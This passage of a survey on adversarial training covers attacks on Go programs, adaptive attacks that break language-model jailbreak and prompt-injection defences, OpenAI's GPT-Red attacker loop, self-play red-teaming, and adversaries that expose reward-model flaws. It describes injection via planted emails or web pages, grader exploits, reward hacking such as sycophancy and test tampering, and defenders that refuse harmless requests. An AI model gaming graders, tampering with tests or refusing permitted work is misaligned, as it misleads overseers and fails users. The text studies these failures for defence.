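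| Program under attack | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, not based on rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
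| KataGo after nine rounds | Newcomer | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same newcomer | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks again used rings, of different sizes or with different stones inside. People find these differences slight and defend against each version equally easily. The networks had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable, so each round fixed a few cases and left the rest for the next adversary. Scoring errors did not contribute to these failures.

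Much of the newcomer's failure was due to its own limits. It took no part in the nine rounds, trained with less than 5% of the program's total compute, and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary, with 26% of the program's compute, won 42% of games against the same program even at 65,536 visits. Testing with the newcomer alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that adversarial training and deeper search had together almost removed the flaw.

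Later work on Go has not settled whether anyone can repair the flaw. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network, part convolutional and part transformer, that recognises rings better. It was tested against the original adversary, which earlier defences had also learned to beat. In August 2026, according to the KataGo project's training log, the developers switched self-play to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary, so the change of architecture alone is no reason to expect robustness.

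Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports this idea with experiments in another two-player game. Policies trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

### Language-model defences and adaptive attackers

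In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get the model to break its designers' rules) and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that adjusted to each defence, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The team checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure they didn't merely exploit the scoring.

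Three of the defences had trained the model on attacks collected or generated beforehand. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case the team tried against StruQ. According to the team, only training that searches for new attacks inside the training loop, as PGD training does, has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it searches for.

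Searching for attacks during training is not enough if the search is weak. Another of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, trained a detector with a min-max objective intended to prepare it for adaptive attackers. The detector missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives more encouraging results. Its method, AdvGame, trains a language model against an attacker that learns at the same time. The researchers tested the model with three established jailbreaking methods (PAIR, TAP and GCG) and with AdvGame's own attacker. They also tested Self-RedTeam, an earlier defence. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

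| Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame reduced the success of its own attacker by 80%, of PAIR by 84% and of TAP by 80%. If training had only hidden flaws from its own attacker, PAIR and TAP should have done much better, so this looks like real repair. The reduction for GCG was smaller, at 59%. PAIR and TAP write human-readable prompts, the kind AdvGame was mainly designed to stop. PAIR, TAP and GCG are all general-purpose methods, though, and Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that don't adapt such methods to the defence. An adapted attacker might regain some of the lost success.

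*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for prompt injection that optimises its attacks against whatever defence it faces. If designers train a detector on those attacks, the benchmark searches again for attacks that still get through. The strongest defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, avoid this contest by restricting where the details of an agent's actions may come from, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. For instance, an agent might be unable to take the recipient of a payment from a web page. Such a rule blocks a class of attacks by construction, provided the software enforces it correctly.

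### When a higher cost of attack is worth having

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have a research team's time and computing power, so a defence that makes attacks harder is useful even if it can be broken. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. The high success rates in their tests don't refute the defenders' point, because they deliberately gave the attackers ample resources and did not study how hard each defence was to break.

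Athalye and colleagues object that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the first defence is no more robust. That is right for an attacker who can easily spare ten seconds. Suppose an attack costs c to find, earns v each time it works, and can be used n times before someone blocks it. The attack is profitable when nv exceeds c. Raising c tenfold deters only attackers whose total gain lies between c and 10c. An attack on a widely used model may work on every copy, which makes n large, so a modest rise in c matters little.

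Good evidence for the reply would be a comparison of the compute attackers need to reach the same success rate with and without the defence, when they know about the defence and can adapt to it. The compute needed for attack would also have to rise faster than the compute needed for defence as designers add more training.

The Go studies come closest to providing this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, resuming the adversary's training against a defended KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate than attacking an undefended one. Tseng and colleagues found a similar increase after their nine rounds, but only when KataGo searched deeply. At 256 visits, the new adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program. But learning to resist attacks during the nine rounds took only an eighteenth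 of the compute used to find them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, though nobody has shown how large it would need to be.

### Testing with a fresh attacker

The training score can't distinguish flaws that were repaired from flaws the attacker can't find, so designers need to test with an attacker that took no part in training. The training attacker's success rate is low partly because the solver has learned that attacker's usual methods. The new attacker should also be adaptive, which Athalye and colleagues define as built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. It should be stronger than the training attacker, because a weak attacker fails whether or not the flaws remain.

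Testing the new attacker on the undefended solver can confirm that it works at all. Designers should use several attackers and count a case as a failure if any of them succeeds. If one attacker fools a classifier on 30% of images and another fools it on a different 30%, the classifier is vulnerable on 60%, but testing with either one alone would reveal only 30%. Someone also has to check the successful attacks because, as Nasr and colleagues warn, attackers can fool the models that often do the grading.

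A successful attack proves that a flaw remains. When attacks fail, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues write. The same is true for a model trained against OpenAI's GPT-Red, or a reward model retrained on an adversary's discoveries.

Robustness results also go out of date as models are updated. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that at most 0.2% of fixed attacks succeeded in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on the newer Fable 5, but 8.19% on the minor update that followed. The update more than halved one measure of exposure on child safety but did not protect the model against simple persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

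Once designers train on a fresh attacker's discoveries, it becomes a training attacker and they need a new one for testing. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which loses its value if it influences the design. New attackers are getting easier to produce. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can break published image defences without help, and in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with full access to the target models devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, including on targets they had not worked on. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks, so their attacks may miss some of the same flaws as the older ones. Human testers are a useful check on this, since they collectively succeeded every time on a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, while automated search succeeded 69% of the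 time.

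## Red-teaming language models with trained attackers

A model that trains on a fixed set of attacks soon learns to resist them, so several groups now train a second language model to keep writing new ones. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and keeps for internal use. OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models.

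### How GPT-Red and its defenders train

GPT-Red learns by playing against a group of defender models that are learning too. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, such as finding a document in a company's files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
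3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. These practice attempts don't count.
4. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the scenario's rules, and a rejected attack earns zero.
5. The system plants the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the task.
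7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI first tried the method on a smaller scale, with tasks in which an attacker writes a message to make the defender break an earlier instruction. It trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could make practice attempts, and a model that kept learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against separate test attacks.

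During these runs, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Two players cycling through the same few strategies could produce the same pattern, so OpenAI tested saved attackers against saved defenders from different points in a run. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender. The defender's score on the test attacks also rose fairly steadily, so both sides seem to have improved.

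A trial on an office vending machine gives some evidence that GPT-Red's wins are real. An AI agent runs the machine, setting prices and ordering stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. A price change can be checked without a model's judgement, so a grading error is unlikely to explain these wins.

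### Who wrote the test attacks

Some of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 used the same attacker that had supplied its training data, while others used attacks written by people. The competition in the table is a public prompt-injection contest from late 2025.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | GPT-Red | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
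| One hard set of direct prompt injections | A specialised OpenAI attacker | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| The competition's original attacks | People | The model resisted all of them |

OpenAI made part of the second test deliberately hard, which helps explain why the first two results look inconsistent. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. A model should do worse on attacks chosen for their success than on ordinary attempts. Wrong labels and ambiguous cases also keep any model from reaching 100% on some of the tests.

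None of these tests used an attacker that was both new to GPT-5.6 and able to adapt to it. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on its attacks. The people in the competition had no part in the training, but they wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 came out, and OpenAI reran them unchanged. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists new attacks from GPT-Red and older attacks from people who weren't involved in its training.

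The Hacker News (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the flagship version of GPT-5.6 failed a direct prompt-injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5. The source of the attacks matters here too, because five of the six direct-injection benchmarks in the GPT-Red paper came from OpenAI's own trained attackers. On the sixth, which uses attacks people wrote for an online game, GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says human experts and external testers also looked for gaps in its safeguards, which comes closer to the missing test.

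### Attacks that exploit the grader

The GPT-Red paper also contains evidence for the second reading. In one task, the defender had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The program that graded the task counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the defender lost the round if it gave an ordinary reply in Chinese. Most people would call this a false fail. A defender trained on enough false fails like this would learn to avoid Chinese whenever a rule mentioned symbols.

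OpenAI says its attackers often use ambiguous cases like this. One of its five in-house benchmarks consists of short attacks that exploit ambiguities in the instructions or the reward function. A model can improve on that benchmark by learning how the grader interprets the rules, without becoming safer.

In other wins, the grader correctly fails the reply, but the mistake has little to do with resisting manipulation. For example, one attacker's prompt called for data nested at least 50 levels deep, which makes a language model likely to leave out a bracket.

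OpenAI uses several filters to keep such wins out. In prompt-injection scenarios, the attacker can edit only text that a real outsider could reach, so it can't win by tampering with the rest of the defender's surroundings. In jailbreak scenarios, a rubric scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. One jailbreak filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the reply would score as harmful without telling the user anything new. Another rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

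Grading errors make up a larger share of an attacker's wins as the defender improves. The competition's human attacks are an extreme case. The grader recorded only one success against GPT-5.6, and human inspection showed that it was a grading error. One win was easy to check, but a long training run produces far more than people can inspect.

### Refusing everything as an empty win

A defender can resist every attack by refusing every request. The attack success rate is then zero, but the defender is useless. The attacker also stops learning, because nothing it tries earns a reward.

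A game can discourage this by including harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites simple prompts so that harmful ones are harder to recognise and harmless ones look suspicious. A classifier then labels the rewritten prompt and the defender's reply. The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward on both parts is the opposite of the defender's.

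If each part is worth one point, three simple defenders would average:

| Defender | Only harmful prompts | Half harmful, half harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 2 | 1 |
| Answers everything | −2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 2 | 2 |

With only harmful prompts, refusing everything scores as well as perfect judgement. The harmless prompts separate the two.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game, every reply the defender gives is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, it would score −1, the lowest possible score, and the attacker could hold it to −1 by sending that prompt every time. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

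The guarantee doesn't show that the defender is useful, because a defender that refuses everything also satisfies it. It also doesn't rule out unsafe replies that the reward model wrongly rates as safe, because the proof defines "safe" by the reward model's rating. And it holds only at equilibrium, which training may never reach.

In prompt-injection scenarios, GPT-Red's defenders earn a reward for finishing the task, which discourages them from refusing everything. Jailbreak scenarios have no such reward. The defender there aims to keep the harm score low, and it can do that perfectly by refusing every request. Pressure to stay helpful must then come from the rest of the training, which for GPT-5.6 included many ordinary tasks. OpenAI says it measures over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, but the GPT-Red paper gives no figures for it.

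Those figures matter because other defences have blocked harmful requests by refusing harmless ones too. Liu and colleagues tested one such defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Harmful replies almost disappeared, but the share of questions the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

AdvGame, the jointly trained attacker and defender described earlier, shows a milder form of the problem, because choosing between two of its versions by attack success alone would favor the less useful model. One version's Llama defender let through only 1.5% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a large collection of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 6.4% for the version that *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* recommends. But it answered only 45.6% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 69.9%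 for the recommended version and 98.8% before training.

Even the recommended version refused many harmless prompts in that test, although its XSTest score rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%. XSTest measures refusals triggered by individual words, while the other test measures those triggered by the form of a request. Designers need both tests because a defender can pass one and fail the other.

### Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO

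*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) presents a third system, AdvGRPO. All three systems use similar training prompts and have results for a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but their rules differ.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One model in both roles | Two separate models | Two separate models |
| Updates | Both roles together | Both models together | Each model in turn, switching every 10 steps |
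| Judge in the Qwen runs | A 7-billion-parameter classifier | A 32-billion-parameter model that compares two replies | GPT-4.1, which scores each reply |
| Harmless prompts | The attacker disguises some of them | The attacker disguises them | The defender sees them undisguised |

AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting a more compliant reply to a harmful prompt or a more evasive reply to a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other. If the attacker instead earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

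AdvGRPO's attacker gets no reward for causing refusals of harmless prompts. It earns most of its reward from a score for the defender's reply to a harmful request. GPT-4.1 rates the reply's relevance (a), harmfulness (c) and level of detail (d), each out of 10, and the score is

a(c + d)/200.

A reply with full marks for relevance and detail but none for harmfulness would still earn the attacker 0.5 out of 1. The defender receives one minus this score, so the formula discourages detailed, relevant replies even when they are safe. A separate reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts counteracts this.

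The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that people shared online.

| System | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
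| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Each row comes from the system's own paper. Every paper used the same untrained model, but its scores differ between papers, probably in part because the papers used different judges. Changes within a row are therefore more informative than differences between rows. By that measure, AdvGame reduced successful attacks the most, and Self-RedTeam lost the least helpfulness.

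AdvGRPO's apparent advantage over AdvGame on XSTest comes almost entirely from different scores for the untrained model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO answers 95.6% of the questions, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame, but they took the AdvGame figure from the AdvGame paper. The untrained model scored 82.4% in that paper and 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, so neither method changed the score much.

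They also suggest that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender, since training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker led to lower attack success than training against the 7-billion-parameter one. That may be right, but the defender also refused more harmless prompts, which could account for some of the improvement. Each result comes from a single run.

### Why the judge and the range of opponents matter

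*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* removed components of AdvGame one at a time, using the Qwen model, to show which ones the system depends on. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
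| Latest models write the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Continued attacker training helped, but how the judge gave its verdicts mattered more. Language models are often better at choosing between two replies than at scoring each one consistently, so a judge that scores replies separately probably makes more mistakes. Training with that judge showed higher rewards but produced a worse defender. The paper takes this as a sign of reward hacking, but notes that the rewards in the two runs came from different judges.

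The largest effect came from changing which version of each model generated the training text. The full system generates attacks and replies using a running average of each model's recent parameters. Using the latest parameters instead made training less stable, perhaps because each model adapted too closely to the other's most recent changes.

All three systems also check the attacker's prompts. In AdvGame, an attack automatically loses to a competing attack if it changes the meaning of the original prompt and the other doesn't. Self-RedTeam subtracts points if a harmful prompt becomes harmless or the reverse. AdvGRPO gives no prompt-quality reward if the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself, which was a common failure in longer conversations.

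Defenders can exploit the judge as well. Switching languages could help a bad reply pass, so AdvGRPO cancels the defender's reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin. GPT-Red's attackers used Chinese for the opposite purpose, to make a good reply fail.

Self-RedTeam provides some evidence that its improvement doesn't depend on one judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a second version with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures, some of which used the original classifier as the judge. If the first model had mainly learned to exploit that classifier's mistakes, training with a different one should have made the scores worse. The two classifiers could still make some of the same mistakes.

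An attacker also needs to train against varied defenders. In early GPT-Red runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that using a group of defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

The smaller systems also produced repetitive attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, which suggests that a changing defender can also keep attacks varied.

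Making the attacker's wording more random seems to be a poor substitute. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this with an attacker trained against one fixed model. Its attacks became slightly more varied, but their success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most still used the same few kinds of story or professional setting. A second technique changed almost nothing. They suggest rewarding new strategies or using several defenders, but have not tested either. They also stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, because the defender might otherwise adapt too closely to a narrow set of attacks.

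Co-training works only while both sides can learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an untrained attacker lost so often that the defender had little to learn from. This is the same disengagement seen in sorting networks, with the roles reversed. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. The average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with this step and 32.1% without it, but results varied widely across the three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

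Training on fixed attacks has the opposite weakness, because the defender soon has nothing left to learn from them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model, a defender trained this way became almost perfectly safe on its training attacks, but 50.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against it, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, the two methods were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

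In tests from outside the training game, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam both helped more against attacks that resembled their training. AdvGame reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama from 58.6% to 6.4%, but this was a weaker test because its training prompts also came from WildJailbreak. It reduced the success rate of DAN attacks only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Self-RedTeam, which trains on single prompts, reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that also uses single prompts, from 30.5% to 18.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. Against X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, the rate fell only from 88% to 80%, or four fewer successes on the 50 harmful requests tested.

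## Adversaries aimed at the evaluator

Some of GPT-Red's wins came from exploiting the grader, and OpenAI filtered them out. Other researchers train an adversary to find such exploits, then use them to correct the evaluator. The adversary earns reward for answers whose proxy score P is higher than their true score G. A solver in training would otherwise find and exploit the same errors, so the search that is a danger on the second reading helps repair the evaluator.

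Nobody can calculate that reward directly, because G is unknown. Each method therefore needs a stand-in for the truth, H, such as a second model, a rule or a set of human labels. The adversary then earns

P − H = (P − G) − (H − G),

which is the evaluator's error minus the stand-in's error. If H is correct, only real mistakes in the evaluator pay. If both make the same mistake, the errors cancel and the adversary gains nothing by finding it. If H wrongly scores a good answer low, the adversary earns reward for a gap that doesn't exist, and the repair gives the evaluator a new error.

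### How a policy exploits a reward model

Most of this work concerns reward models. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and designers train a network R to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ is

1 / (1 + e^(R(y₁) − R(y₀))),

so a lead of two points predicts a preference 88% of the time. The designers then freeze the network and train a language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

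As the policy changes, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the scores become less reliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, called overoptimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, but the answers' quality, as people would judge it, improves at first and then often falls.

To measure this without constant human checks, researchers often use a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labels the pairs used to train a much smaller reward model, and later measures the policy's true quality. G is then known exactly, although it is only another model's score.

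### A second reward model as the stand-in

In Adv-RM, the method from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the adversary is a language model and H is a second reward model. Each round has five steps:

1. The adversary answers a prompt, and both reward models score the answer.
2. If the target model's score R₁ beats the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the adversary earns R₁ − λR₂, where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is about 10. Otherwise it earns much less.
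3. The system keeps the answers that pass this threshold and have an unusually large gap between the two scores.
4. It pairs each of these with an above-average ordinary answer and labels the adversary's answer as worse.
5. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch.

Because λ is large, the adversary looks mainly for answers that the second model scores very low, and avoids any that fool both models. The system normalises the scores to average 0. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both earns −27. In a test against a gold model, giving the two scores equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

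Disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversary's answers.

The researchers also had four people judge attacks on three leading reward models, with 50 pairs for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's answer higher than the other answer in the pair but people thought it was worse. The adversary had only 8 billion parameters, but it succeeded 100% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron and 79% against the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Training an ordinary policy for too long produced such pairs only 18% to 24% of the time. The flaws differed between models. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron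 to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron to text without punctuation.

These checks also show that the stand-in is imperfect. In about a fifth of the pairs for the largest model, people did not rate the adversary's answer as worse. Labelling those answers as worse would train the reward model on a preference that people don't have.

The researchers measured the effect on later training using 8-billion-parameter reward models and policies. The policy peaked after about 80 steps with an ordinary reward model, but kept improving for two to three times as long with Adv-RM. Training with Adv-RM was also more stable than with an ensemble's average score or with RRM, which adds randomly chosen answers from other prompts to the training data. In the gold-model experiments, Adv-RM made the best policy only slightly better, and its main benefit was that quality fell less after the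 peak.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversary's answers were too similar.

### Edits that should not improve an answer

An adversary can avoid relying on a second model if its method of making bad answers guarantees that they are bad. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) start from the rule that damaging an answer should not raise its score. Their system adds typos, swaps words or inserts an unrelated sentence, then penalises the reward model by the square of any increase in score. For some of the word swaps, it uses the reward model's gradient to pick replacements likely to raise the score. It also makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the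 network, much as PGD does with pixels.

The rule is nearly always right, but it covers only the kinds of damage the designers thought of. It doesn't help with answers that are fluent, relevant and false, so for those the method still depends on the human labels in the ordinary training data.

The table gives attack success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. In the first three columns, the attacker had up to 512 steps to edit a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. In the last column, an attack succeeded if an unrelated sentence raised the preferred answer's score.

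| Adversarial training | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps only | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences only | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Another language model generated the plausible swaps, which were not used in training. The combined method hardly lowered their success rate, but it raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 49 to 83. Training against one kind of damage therefore made another kind somewhat harder to inflict but did not remove the flaw.

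The later policies improved modestly. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared answers from 8-billion-parameter policies trained with the two kinds of reward model. It preferred the combined method's policy 46.1% of the time and the ordinary reward model's policy 39.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. With a weaker penalty on drift, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences were statistically significant. Stronger adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences, but the policies trained with it were about as good. Resistance to exploitation therefore seems to help in a way that accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure.

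### A Hacker and an Auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to detect when a policy is exploiting it. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The adversary, the Hacker, is a language model. Its reward is R + λ log A, minus a penalty for drift, where R is the reward model's score, so it does best with answers that score highly and that the Auditor rates as likely genuine.

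The Auditor needs labelled examples of genuine and bad answers. For the genuine ones, the system uses answers that people preferred in the original data, after checking them against a separate measure for each task. Bad examples are harder to choose, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good. The system looks for Hacker answers that score well above the one people preferred. It also looks at whether moving from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer changes the activations in a different direction from moving to the preferred answer.

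H therefore combines human labels with an assumption about what exploitation looks like inside the network. Beigi and colleagues tested the assumption by training another Auditor on bad examples verified with task-specific measures. They compared the Auditors by AUC, the probability that a genuine answer gets a higher value of A than an exploitative one. The AUC was 0.80 with verified examples and 0.82 with the original method, so the assumption seems to work on the tasks they studied.

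In the second stage, the system freezes the Auditor and trains a new policy on the reward R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. If γ = 2, an answer with R = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.73 when A is 0.9 but only 0.04 when A is 0.2.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming includes writing the expected outputs into a program or tampering with the tests. The last column gives the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt, measured by held-out tests.

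| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

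The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. It also cut code gaming by two thirds, but gaming remained above its starting level. On a separate summarisation task, summaries averaged 157 tokens with the Auditor and 341 with the original reward model.

The last two rows use discoveries from the same Hacker, so they differ in how the system used those discoveries. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen too, and the policy gets more reward when A rises, so it also trains against the Auditor. A better explanation is that the activations contain information that a single score discards. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high scores. The reward model's average was 0.91 for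 the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, while the Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result using a source of truth outside the reward model. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised good answers to legal questions, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each, and law students reviewed the pairs. Eight reward models chose the good answer 62% of the time on average on the types of flaw each handled worst. Retraining on some of the flawed answers raised this to 70%. HARVE instead finds the directions in the activations that separate the flawed answers from the good ones and makes the reward model's final layer less sensitive to them, which raised the average to 86%. Both studies suggest that even after a gap is found, simply adding examples of it to the training data can be a weak repair.

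### When the stand-in makes the same mistakes

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives high scores to 10% of bad answers, and the stand-in also wrongly accepts 30% of those. The adversary can at best help repair the other 70%, which leaves 3% of bad answers with high scores. The repaired reward model now appears to have no errors when checked against the stand-in, but a policy trained on that model can still exploit the remaining 3%. More rounds wouldn't help, because the adversary gets no reward for finding answers that the stand-in accepts.

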